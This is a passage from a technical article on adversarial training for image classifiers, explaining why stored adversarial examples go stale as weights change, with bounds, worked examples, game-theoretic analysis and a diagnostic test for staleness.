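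Goodfellow and colleagues used this to write adversarial training for logistic regression without running an attack at all:

loss = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ always uses the current weights. A stored perturbation uses the signs of the old ones. Wherever a weight has kept its sign, the perturbation still lowers the margin by ε times the size of that weight. Wherever the sign has flipped, it raises the margin by that amount. The total cost to the margin is:

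ε(‖w‖₁ − 2 × the total size of the weights whose sign has flipped)

Take ε = 0.1, old weights (3, 2, 1, 1), new weights (2, −2, 3, −1) and an image with label +1.

| Old weight | New weight | Stored perturbation | Margin it costs | Fresh perturbation | Margin it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
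| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.2 | | 0.8 |

Suppose the image has a clean margin of 0.5. The stored perturbation reduces it to 0.3, so the classifier is still correct, but a fresh perturbation reduces it to −0.3 and causes a misclassification. The logistic loss is 0.55 on the stored example and 0.85 on the fresh one.

The stored perturbation reduced the old model's margin by 0.7, so it has lost more than two thirds of its effect. If the flipped weights made up more than half of ‖w‖₁, the stored perturbation would make the image easier to classify than the clean one. If the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, gains and losses would cancel on average, and the stored perturbation would have no more effect than random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same cancellation to explain why training on noise gives so little protection.

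If all four weights had grown tenfold and kept their signs, the stored perturbation would still be the worst one, so how much the weights change does not by itself determine whether the perturbation is stale.

### How the error grows with the distance the weights move

For models with a curved loss, there is a general bound on the error, though it needs strong assumptions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, derived the inequalities behind it. They assume that the loss is smooth, so that its gradients change gradually:

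- When the weights move by a distance D, the gradient with respect to the image changes by at most B·D.
- When the image moves by a distance r, the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most A·r.

They also assume that the loss is strongly concave in the image, so within the permitted region it forms a single dome with downward curvature of at least μ everywhere.

Now let x_old be the worst image for the old weights and x_new the worst image for the current ones. At the old weights, x_old was the top of the dome, so no permitted move from it led uphill. Moving the weights by D can tilt the dome at x_old by at most B·D. Because the dome curves downward at a rate of at least μ, an uphill slope of B·D must level off within a distance of B·D/μ. The new top can't be farther away than that:

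distance from x_old to x_new ≤ (B/μ) · D

By the other smoothness assumption, the error in the weight gradient is at most A times this distance:

gradient error ≤ (A·B/μ) · D

In plain gradient descent, each update moves the weights by the learning rate η times the length of the gradient. If that length never exceeds G, then n updates move the weights by at most η·n·G, and so:

gradient error ≤ (A·B/μ) · η · n · G

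The possible error therefore grows with the learning rate times the number of updates. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the bound 100 times smaller if the gradients stay the same length. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every update points the same way. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, the distance the weights move would grow with the square root of the number of updates, so 1,954 updates (the greatest age with k = 5 on CIFAR-10) would move them only about 44 times as far as one update.

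Under the same assumptions, the stored example's loss can fall below the robust loss by at most B²D²/(2μ). This bound grows with the square of the distance, while the bound on the gradient error grows in proportion to the distance. Soon after a refresh, a stored example can have nearly the full worst-case loss and still give a noticeably wrong gradient.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives a bound of the same form for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions.

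### Why the worst perturbation can jump

The concavity assumption fails for real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from random restarts and reached similar losses at many separate peaks. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, or roughly 80% of the length of a full-sized FGSM perturbation. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle, whereas a concave loss could not fall below the lower of its two endpoints.

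The peaks are almost equally high, so a small update can make a different one the highest. The worst perturbation then jumps across the region instead of moving a short distance, and the bound on its movement no longer holds.

The worst perturbation can jump even in the linear case, where the loss has no curvature and μ is zero. If a weight changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the worst perturbation of the input it multiplies moves by 2ε, from one limit to the other. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) allows for such jumps by adding a term proportional to ε to its bound on how much the gradient of the robust loss can change. That term does not shrink as the change in the weights gets smaller.

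A jump may weaken the stored example only slightly at first. In the linear example, the stored perturbation loses only 2ε × 0.01 of its effect on the margin. In a network whose peaks are almost equally high, the old peak is still nearly the worst point just after another overtakes it. The stored example becomes much weaker when further updates lower its peak but not the others, which is what training on stored examples does.

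### Training ages the examples it uses

If the weights drifted at random, small changes would raise the loss on a stored example about as often as they lowered it. Training is not random. Let g_s be the weight gradient at the stored example and g_w the weight gradient at the current worst perturbation. For a small update on the stored example, the two losses change by approximately:

stored loss: −η‖g_s‖²

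robust loss: −η(g_s · g_w)

A small gradient step on the stored example lowers the stored loss unless that loss's gradient, g_s, is already zero. The same step lowers the robust loss only to the extent that the robust loss's gradient, g_w, agrees with g_s, and raises it if the two point in opposing directions. When the example is fresh and exactly the worst case, the gradients are equal and both losses fall together. Once the gradients differ, the gap between the losses widens whenever g_s · g_w is less than ‖g_s‖².

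Training on a fresh example also lowers the loss at that point, but the program then discards the example and searches for a new one, whereas it reuses a stored example. With k = 5, the model has already trained on each altered image four times before its last use. If the developer generates the examples once and trains for 100 epochs, the model has trained on each one 99 times before its last use. Networks in one-step training easily learned to resist one particular attack, and a fixed set of altered images is even more specific than that.

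A linear classifier shows how this can make a model more vulnerable. Suppose one input is only weakly related to the label: its value times the label is 0.05 in every image, and ε is 0.1. If the weight on this input was positive when the examples were generated, the stored perturbation lowers that product by 0.1 to −0.05, so the input predicts the opposite label in the stored examples.

Each update on these examples pushes the weight down by an amount proportional to 0.05. The weight falls to zero, turns negative and keeps falling. This lowers the loss on the stored examples, but the model now relies on a pattern that exists only in them. The more negative the weight becomes, the more a fresh attack can exploit it.

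Fresh perturbations prevent this. While the weight is positive, they push it down in the same way. Once the weight is negative, the attack reverses and adds 0.1, so the value becomes 0.15 and the next update pushes the weight back up. The weight stays close to zero, where an attacker can gain little from it.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed this behaviour in logistic regression trained on exact worst-case perturbations. They constructed a deliberately extreme dataset with one strong input and a huge number of inputs weaker than the attack limit. The weights on the weak inputs oscillate around zero, and a large learning rate amplifies the swings. The signs of these weights define the worst perturbation, so it can keep changing long into training. The robust loss rises again infinitely often, even though the examples are always fresh. Balcan,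 Pukdee and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never settle, even for a linear classifier.

### Measuring how close an example is to the maximum

Wang and colleagues wanted a way to tell how well an attack had solved the inner maximisation. They proposed the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an adversarial example x_adv made from a clean image x, it is:

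FOSC = max over permitted x′ of (x′ − x_adv) · ∇ₓL(θ, x_adv, y)

This is the most that the loss could still rise, judging by the gradient at x_adv alone. With a limit of ε on each pixel value, it has a simple formula:

FOSC = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − (x_adv − x) · ∇ₓL

A lower value is better. FOSC is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel value is at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear example, with lost margin as the loss, the fresh perturbation has a FOSC of zero. The stored one has a FOSC of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is also how much lower its loss is than the fresh one's.

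In a network, FOSC can fail to detect a stale example. FOSC depends only on the gradient at one point, so it is also zero at a peak in the loss much lower than the highest one. If the model has learned a stored example so well that the loss there is flat, the gradient nearly vanishes and FOSC is close to zero, even though the example is now useless for training.

Wang and colleagues found FOSC informative for fresh examples. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD-10 and sorted the examples into 20 groups by FOSC. As FOSC decreased, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly. They also trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks had trained on examples with FOSC concentrated near zero, although the distribution of the loss on the training examples was almost the same for every step size.

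Their convergence theorem covers training on imperfect examples. Suppose that every example has a FOSC of at most τ. Under the smoothness and concavity assumptions, and with a suitable learning rate, the average squared length of the robust loss gradient over T updates is at most:

4σ√(CΔ/T) + 2A²τ/μ

In this formula, σ measures the noise from using minibatches, Δ is how far the robust loss starts above its minimum, and C is a constant that depends on the smoothness of the loss. Longer training shrinks the term with T but not the term with τ, so it can't make up for poor examples.

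The proof depends on the value of τ, not on how the examples were found, so it also applies to stored examples whose FOSC stays below τ. If a stored example was the exact worst case for the old weights, the assumptions limit its current FOSC to 2ε√d · B · D, where d is the number of pixel values. A longer refresh interval lets D grow, and the error that training cannot remove may grow with it. A small gradient means only that training has levelled off, and the robust loss could still be high.

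### Example quality matters more late in training

The theorem treats all stages of training alike, but Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that good examples matter most near the end. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network for 120 epochs, using FGSM for the first 20 and PGD after that. The final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Its PGD examples late in training were also better, with more than 35% having a FOSC between 0 and 0.1, compared with less than 30% for the other model.

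They then built a method that stops PGD on each image as soon as FOSC falls below a target, and gradually lowers that target during training. On CIFAR-10, the target starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100. They compared this method with full-strength PGD throughout training and with an earlier method that increases the number of PGD steps over time. The table shows accuracy under PGD-20 and under C&W, an attack that uses a different loss function.

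| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | Full-strength PGD throughout | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8-layer | More PGD steps over time | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8-layer | Falling FOSC target | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide | Full-strength PGD throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | More PGD steps over time | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide | Falling FOSC target | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

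Compared with full-strength PGD, the falling target improved accuracy by two to three points under PGD-20 but by less than one point under C&W. The figures have no measure of spread, so the C&W gains could be noise. Still, the falling target used weaker examples early in training without reducing robustness. The method that adds PGD steps over time also starts with weaker examples, but it lost more than four points under C&W on the wide network. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may keep a network from learning useful features.

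This timing could suit a developer who stores examples, because stored examples usually go stale fastest early in training, when their quality seems to matter least. But the weak examples in these experiments were all freshly generated. An FGSM example made for the current weights still reflects what the model has just learned, whereas the model may already have fitted a stored example several times.

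## How training goes wrong between refreshes

Training on old examples can harm a model in two ways. The model can learn to resist the stored examples while new ones still fool it. It can also cycle between weaknesses, with the training after each refresh removing one and bringing back another. Generating new examples before every small update largely prevents this cycling. Keeping old examples alongside new ones also reduces it, though more slowly, and gives little protection against attacks unlike any in the store.

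### Learning the stored examples

A simple case is the model in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, which after retraining resisted about 90% of its old adversarial examples but was easy to fool with new ones. It classified images of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy, using a pretrained image network followed by a small classifier. The old examples came from FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack, all run before retraining. Retraining changed only the small classifier, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%.

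The paper gives no accuracy figure for new adversarial examples, so we can't tell from it how large the failure was. Retraining the whole network might have worked better, because the pretrained part kept whatever weaknesses it had.

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained a network on MNIST, ran FGSM against it, and retrained it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The retrained network misclassified only 1.5% of test images when FGSM was run against the original network, but 89.2% when it was run against the retrained one.

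The network had learned to resist the perturbations that FGSM produces against the old weights. It hadn't just memorised the stored examples, because it had not trained on these test images. Storing more examples of the same age would therefore probably not have helped. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which FGSM stops working against the model, because here FGSM still worked well once it targeted the new weights.

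Something similar happened with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers had trained an attacking program that beat it by capturing ring-shaped groups of its stones, because KataGo misjudges how vulnerable such groups are. KataGo's developer then added hand-made positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the new version, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken, and it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same strategy.

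A developer could respond by repeating the process until no new attacks are left. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with "fooling images", patterns that people can't recognise but a network labels with near certainty. They made these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters images and keeps those that the network classifies most confidently. They then trained a new network with the fooling images as an extra class, evolved new images against it, and repeated this, adding the new images to the old ones each time.

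On MNIST, the first round added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, and each later round added 1,000. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the set. The evolutionary algorithm could still produce images that the newest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. These were made with the same kind of pattern generator, but the network had never seen pictures like them. It had apparently learned the general look of the generator's output, which Nguyen and colleagues suspect is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

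Experiments with fooling images are only loosely comparable to adversarial training. Fooling images don't start from a real image or stay within an ε bound, and the network can reject them as a separate class instead of having to recover a correct label. The experiments do suggest that training on old examples protects against new ones when both share something the model can learn to recognise.

### Swinging between two weaknesses

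The second failure is easiest to see in an invented example with a single weight. Suppose θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a model relies on feature A instead of feature B. Attack A corrupts feature A and causes a loss of θ, while attack B corrupts feature B and causes a loss of 1 − θ. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so its minimum is 0.5, at θ = 0.5.

Training starts at that best point, where the two attacks tie. We assume the program stores attack A in any tie. Each training step then moves θ by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the loss under the stored attack.

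With a refresh every five steps, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 before the program runs a new attack. The loss under the stored attack also falls to 0.25, so training seems to be going well. But attack B now causes a loss of 0.75. The program stores attack B, the next five steps bring θ back to 0.5, and the cycle starts again.

| Steps between refreshes | Range of θ | Lowest loss under the stored attack | Highest robust loss |
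|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Until θ reaches the end of its range, the highest robust loss is 0.5 plus the step size times the number of steps between refreshes. Halving the step size therefore helps as much as refreshing twice as often, which is consistent with the earlier bound on how the gradient error grows as the weights move. With 20 steps between refreshes, θ would eventually move from 0 to 1 and back, and the robust loss would be at its highest at every refresh.

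The example assumes that the model can reduce one weakness only by increasing the other. A real network may be able to resist both attacks at once, which would make it less likely to swing between the two weaknesses.

Hamm and Mehra saw the swing on MNIST when they ran 80 rounds of their procedure. In each round, they retrained the network on clean images and only the newest adversarial examples. The table shows error rates on test images perturbed with FGSM against different versions of the network.

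| Network tested | Perturbed against the original | Perturbed against the round 1 network | Perturbed against the tested network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 56.6% | 98.3% |
| After round 1 | 1.5% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| After round 2 | 84.1% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| After round 80 | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |

Round 2 fixed the weakness round 1 left, but undid nearly all of round 1's gain. By round 80 the swings seem to have died down, and the network misclassified only 4.3% of the images perturbed against it with FGSM. But when Hamm and Mehra trained a separate neural network to produce the perturbations, the round 80 network misclassified 88.7% of images.

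They also trained a network with new FGSM examples before every update. It misclassified 3.4% of images perturbed against itself and 13.0% of those perturbed against the original network. At three of the four perturbation limits they tried, it made fewer errors on images perturbed against itself than the network with 80 rounds of retraining did. These tests also used only FGSM.

On CIFAR-10, the swing was mostly absent. At the smallest limit, the error rate on images perturbed against the original network was 42.5% after round 1 and 42.2% after round 2. The second round did not undo the first, possibly because round 1 had removed much less of the weakness than on MNIST, leaving less to undo. More rounds did not reliably help. After 40 rounds, the error rate on images perturbed against the network itself had risen from 53.3% to 58.8% at the smallest limit but fallen from 53.3% to 33.8% at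 the largest.

### Best responses that never settle

Balcan and colleagues proved that the swings can go on forever. They treat adversarial training as a game in which an attacker and a learner take turns. The attacker finds the exact worst perturbation for the learner's latest classifier, and the learner then finds the best classifier for those fixed examples. Neither player takes earlier rounds into account.

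Their proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The classifier is linear and has two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1.
- The learner minimises the hinge loss, which penalises any example with a margin below 1, plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.
- Each feature i has an average value of yμᵢ, so its averages in the two classes are mirror images.
- The features are independent of each other once the label is known.
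- The attacker can change each feature by at most ε.

They call a feature non-robust if the size of μᵢ is at most ε, which lets the attacker cancel or reverse the feature's average relation to the label. They prove in their first theorem that if the learner gives such a feature a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and that a negative weight is likewise followed by a zero or positive one.

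One experiment has many weak features with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. The attack reverses each feature's relation to the label, as it did for the weak input in the earlier linear example. But here the learner fits the reversed features completely before the attacker responds, so the weights on those features keep switching sign.

This theorem alone doesn't rule out convergence, because the weights could change sign every round and still shrink towards zero. Balcan and colleagues rule it out for data with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with a fixed probability, while each weak feature has an average below ε/2 and a limited variance. If there are enough weak features and λ is large enough, the weights never converge.

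The game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own move. The equilibrium classifier is unique and gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The attacker shifts each of these features by exactly its average, often less than the full ε, so that the feature no longer helps predict the label. Alternating best responses can fail to reach this equilibrium because the attacker always uses the full ε, which makes the feature misleading.

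Whether fresh examples fix the problem depends on how far the learner trains before the next attack. In the proof, every round starts with fresh examples, but training still fails because the learner trains all the way to the best classifier for them.

Balcan and colleagues instead put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the loss, which is possible because the classifier is linear. They call this Optimal Adversarial Training and prove that its solution ignores the non-robust features. With gradient descent, this is equivalent to generating fresh adversarial examples before every update. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches that solution, and Feng and Paudice's results on large learning rates show that the weights can keep oscillating even when the examples are fresh.

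In the experiment with the weak features, the alternating method reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal Adversarial Training reached 70% on both, which is about the best a classifier that relies on the strong feature could do here, since that feature was correct 70% of the time.

Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s on MNIST, with ε at 64/255, and varied the number of updates between attacks. With one update per attack, the alternating method and Optimal Adversarial Training had similar robust accuracy. A second update reduced the alternating method's robust accuracy by 10%, and a third by almost 20%, while Optimal Adversarial Training improved slightly with more updates. At the default of five updates per attack, the alternating method's robust accuracy was about 20% after ten rounds, while Optimal Adversarial Training's was about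 80%.

Balcan and colleagues present alternating best responses as a model of ordinary adversarial training. But the usual method makes only one update per attack, so the theorem better describes periodic generation with a long refresh interval. We can't tell from the MNIST figures how many updates are safe for a deep network, since that also depends on how far each update moves the weights.

### Keeping old examples alongside new ones

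When two sides alternate best responses, each responds only to the other's last move. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each side instead plays its best response to the other's whole history, as if the opponent picked one of its past moves at random. Robinson proved in the same year that each side's average play approaches the set of equilibrium strategies in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Moon (2026) recounts this result in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*.

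In adversarial training, the classifier would train on the examples from every refresh so far. The attacker would look for perturbations that raise the average loss across all past classifiers.

A developer might keep the old examples but still generate new ones against only the current model. In the invented example, training then uses the average loss over all stored attacks, so each step is 0.05 times the difference between the shares of A and B in the store. With a refresh every five steps, the robust loss still reaches 0.75 before the first refresh. The first four refreshes all add attack B, so the store holds four copies of B and one of A by the time θ passes 0.5. Training then pushes θ too far the other way, and the robust loss peaks again at 0.73.

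Later peaks in the robust loss are lower, at 0.61 and then 0.59, because each new attack changes the mix less. The peaks take more than 100 training steps to fall to 0.59. Attacking before every step would have kept the robust loss at or below 0.55 from the start.

Full fictitious play's guarantee applies only to the average of the classifiers it trains, so a developer who keeps only the latest one gets no benefit from it. In the invented example, the classifier's best response to the attack history is θ = 0 or θ = 1, unless the two attacks have been equally common. The average of θ approaches 0.5, while the latest model usually has a robust loss of 1. Averaging the weights works here because the loss is linear in θ. A neural network's loss is not linear in its weights, so the exact method has to keep every past classifier and pick one at random for each prediction.

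The average can also approach equilibrium slowly. Researchers measure the remaining distance by the gap, the total that both sides could still gain by changing their strategies. In games of the same form as the invented example, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds if each side breaks ties by a fixed rule, so cutting it to a tenth can take 100 times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten moves per side in which the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how slow this can get. In one of its games, with 20 moves per side, the reduction takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. These games are special constructions, and adversarial training may not behave like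 them. But Robinson's guarantee does not cover neural networks, because they have infinitely many possible weights.

This kind of guarantee holds only if both the attacker and the defender respond to the history of moves. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017) gives a counterexample in which only the attacker responds to the history. The attacker chooses each move using the history and some randomness, and the defender sees that move and plays the best response to it. In the worst case, the average of the defender's responses scores at most −1/5, although a single fixed response would score 0. A developer who trains only on the newest stored examples is in the same position as this defender.

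*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) uses fictitious play to defend image classifiers against universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds the same change to every image. To avoid storing every past classifier, the method trains a single network on a weighted mix of all past perturbations and generates new attacks against only that network.

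On CIFAR-10, this network was more accurate than one trained on fresh PGD examples, both on clean images and under a new universal perturbation. The PGD-trained network had almost no resistance to universal perturbations that large. Pérolat and colleagues trained their own network for 10,000 updates between attacks, with minibatches of 256, or about 51 epochs. That is a very long refresh interval, but a single perturbation for all images gives the attacker far less freedom than a separate one for each. They did not compare the method with training on only the newest universal perturbation, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the old ones.

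The Go experiments test the effect of old examples more directly. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo's training data still included games from all earlier rounds. With moderate search before each move, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker, so it did not return to its old weaknesses.

KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks. The ninth attacker won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Both won with new variants of the attack on ring-shaped groups.

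Keeping old examples is therefore most useful when old attacks are likely to become effective again. If a fresh attack keeps finding perturbations unlike any in the store, new examples are more useful than stored ones. Szegedy and colleagues did not test their pool, so it offers no evidence either way.

The storage needed depends on how much of the method the developer adopts. A universal perturbation takes up as much space as one image. A separate perturbation for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 154 megabytes per refresh, at one byte per value. That is manageable for a small dataset, but the total grows with the number of images, their size and the number of refreshes.

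Old examples also take training time away from new ones. If the developer weights all refreshes equally, the newest examples make up a tenth of the training data after ten refreshes. The formula that Pérolat and colleagues use gives old data even more weight. After ten rounds, the clean images get 36% of the weight and the newest perturbation gets less than 1%.

The attacker's half of fictitious play takes the most computation. An attack on the average of n past classifiers needs n times as many passes as an attack on one. Refreshing every k epochs cuts the attack's computation by a factor of k, so attacking k classifiers cancels the saving. With a refresh every five epochs, attacking more than five saved classifiers takes more computation than generating fresh examples at every training step.

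## Measuring how stale the examples are

A developer can measure staleness by comparing the model's accuracy on stored examples with its accuracy on fresh ones. The test also needs a stronger attack, because a model that has learned to resist its training attack does well on both stored and fresh examples.

### The three-way test

Before training, the developer sets aside about 1,000 images from the training set. At a refresh, the program attacks these images in the same way as the training images and stores the results. At later checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), it measures three accuracies:

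```
H ← 1,000 images kept out of training
at a refresh:
    S ← attack(θ, H)
at each later checkpoint:
    stored ← accuracy of θ on S
    fresh  ← accuracy of θ on attack(θ, H)
    strong ← accuracy of θ on strong_attack(θ, H)
```

The strong attack could be AutoAttack, or PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. If stored accuracy is well above fresh accuracy, the examples are stale. If fresh accuracy is well above strong accuracy, the training attack is weak. Here are two invented runs:

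| Invented run | Stored | Fresh | Strong | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 45% | 44% | Stale examples |
| B | 75% | 74% | 10% | Weak attack |

In run A, the stored examples have lost much of their strength, so the developer should refresh them more often. The training attack is strong enough, since the stronger attack lowers accuracy by only one more point.

In run B, more frequent refreshes would change almost nothing because fresh examples are no stronger than stored ones, so the developer needs a better training attack. Without the strong attack, the developer would see only 75% and 74% and might think the model was robust.

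Hamm and Mehra's MNIST network, which after one round of retraining resisted old perturbations but not new ones, is a real case of staleness.

Zheng and colleagues' results isolate the effect of weak attacks, because they trained these MNIST networks on fresh adversarial examples throughout. The table shows the networks' accuracy under three test attacks.

| Training attack | FGSM | PGD-40 | PGD-100 |
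|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 81.84% | 15.82% | 4.17% |
| PGD-10 | 94.32% | 34.92% | 16.90% |
| PGD-40 | 97.37% | 96.21% | 94.69% |

Each step moved a pixel value by 0.01, so even ten steps could cover only a third of the 0.3 limit. Testing only with FGSM would have made the network trained with PGD-10 look excellent.

### Running the test

At each refresh, accuracy on stored and fresh examples should match, apart from small differences due to random starts. If it doesn't, the program probably has a bug, such as attacking and testing the model in different modes.

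With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A gap of one or two points between accuracy on stored and fresh examples may therefore be noise, but a gap of 25 points is not.

Running a fresh PGD-10 attack on 1,000 images takes 2% of the computation needed to attack all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. On the same 1,000 images, PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts takes 50 times as much computation as PGD-10. That is about the same as regenerating the whole training set once, so it makes sense to run the stronger attack at only a few checkpoints or on fewer images.

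Because the model never trains on the held-out images, the test measures only how much the weight changes have weakened the stored perturbations. During training, the model may also have fitted the particular images in the store. To check for this, the developer can repeat the test on 1,000 of the stored training examples. If the gap between stored and fresh accuracy is larger on these than on the held-out images, that suggests the model has fitted the stored images.

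Random crops and flips can weaken stored examples further. Zheng and colleagues point out that a perturbation loses strength when the program adds it to a differently cropped copy of the image. A test on uncropped images misses this loss, so the test should crop and flip images the way the training program does.

The developer should also record the average loss in each case. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so the loss on a stored example can fall a lot while the model still misclassifies it. Comparing the loss on stored and fresh examples also works where the loss is flat, whereas FOSC does not.

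### When stored examples are stronger than fresh ones

When the model's accuracy is lower on stored examples than on fresh ones, the fresh attack is usually failing because of gradient masking.

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) trained networks with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, saving each network after every epoch. They ran FGSM against the saved versions and tested the best version on the resulting examples. Examples from early epochs fooled it more often than those from late epochs. Vivek and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned during training to generate weaker examples.

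One proposal is to report the lowest accuracy across all the saved versions, which was 56.09% for the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Even that figure may be far too high, because all the test examples came from a one-step attack.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, looked for the same effect between separately trained networks. With ordinary training, examples from a partly trained ResNet-18 cut another ResNet-18's accuracy to 2.20%, while examples from the fully trained version cut it only to 22.40%. The effect also appeared in networks that FGSM training had left open to iterative attacks, but not in networks that could withstand such attacks. Miller and Vosoughi suggest that the loss of a partly trained network curves less, so attacks on it are less likely to get stuck at peaks that other networks don't share.

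An old example can therefore be stronger than a new one, but apparently not when the model is truly robust. If the model's accuracy is much lower on stored examples than on fresh ones, the developer should run the strong attack before trusting either figure.

A model with this pattern fails one of the four checks in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026). That check requires attacks on the model itself to do at least as much damage as examples made for another model. The other three require a one-step attack to have some success, an iterative attack to be at least as strong as the one-step attack, and accuracy to fall smoothly as ε grows.

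Cairns and colleagues study a classifier that sees each training image only once and sorts images by comparing them with stored categories. They call examples "stale" if they were made against an earlier version of the classifier. Training on examples made against a fixed version seemed to protect the classifier when they tested it on examples made for a different network, but the protection collapsed when they attacked the final classifier directly. Examples made for a different network therefore can't replace the fresh attack in the three-way test.

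### Signs in the training curves

Training curves can also show staleness, with no extra computation. If the stored examples have become too easy, the training loss jumps when fresh ones replace them, then falls until the next refresh, which gives the curve a sawtooth shape. Loss varies a lot between single minibatches, so the developer can measure the jump by comparing the average loss over a few dozen minibatches before and after the refresh.

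Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) show an extreme version of this jump in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They trained a network on clean images and then switched to fresh PGD examples. The training loss rose almost vertically at the switch and then fell gradually.

The jump in loss combines the effect of the changed weights with any fitting of particular images, so the three-way test still helps separate them. The curve can also be smooth when something is wrong. In run B, the loss would barely move at a refresh, because the fresh examples are as weak as the old ones.

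Another warning sign is that training loss on the stored examples keeps falling while robust accuracy, measured with fresh attacks on held-out images, stays flat. But the same pattern can appear when every training example is fresh, because a model can overfit its training images. Gupta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on fresh PGD examples and got 37.0% robust accuracy after 155 epochs, compared with 40.6% when they stopped soon after the first learning rate cut. In the three-way test, staleness would separate stored and fresh accuracy on held-out images, while ordinary overfitting would leave them close together.

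### How a finished model handles its old examples

Gupta and colleagues measured how strong examples from each stage of training were against the finished model. They trained a WideResNet, a wide image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with fresh PGD-10 examples at ε = 8/255. They then ran the same attack on test images using the weights from earlier epochs, and tested the finished model on the resulting images.

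The finished model classified 86.8% of clean images correctly and did almost as well on adversarial examples from the early epochs. Its accuracy on examples made against itself was 48.5%. Examples made after the first cut in the learning rate, which came after epoch 100, were much stronger than those made just before it. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

These results can be compared with a model's accuracy on examples made for separately trained models. Gupta and colleagues attacked a similar WideResNet, which had 49.7% accuracy on examples made against itself. Its accuracy was 65.7% and 69.4% on examples made for two other adversarially trained copies, and 86.7% on examples made for a copy trained on clean images. Examples from the early epochs were about as weak as those made for a model trained on clean images. The 70% accuracy on stored examples in run A would mean that they were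 no stronger than examples made for a separate adversarially trained model.

This experiment tests examples from different stages of training on the final model, but a developer needs to know how long examples from one epoch stay useful in the next few. An early example may also be weak because the model that produced it had learned little, not just because the example is old. Testing it on a model from a few epochs later would help separate these two causes.

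### Leaving out the early examples

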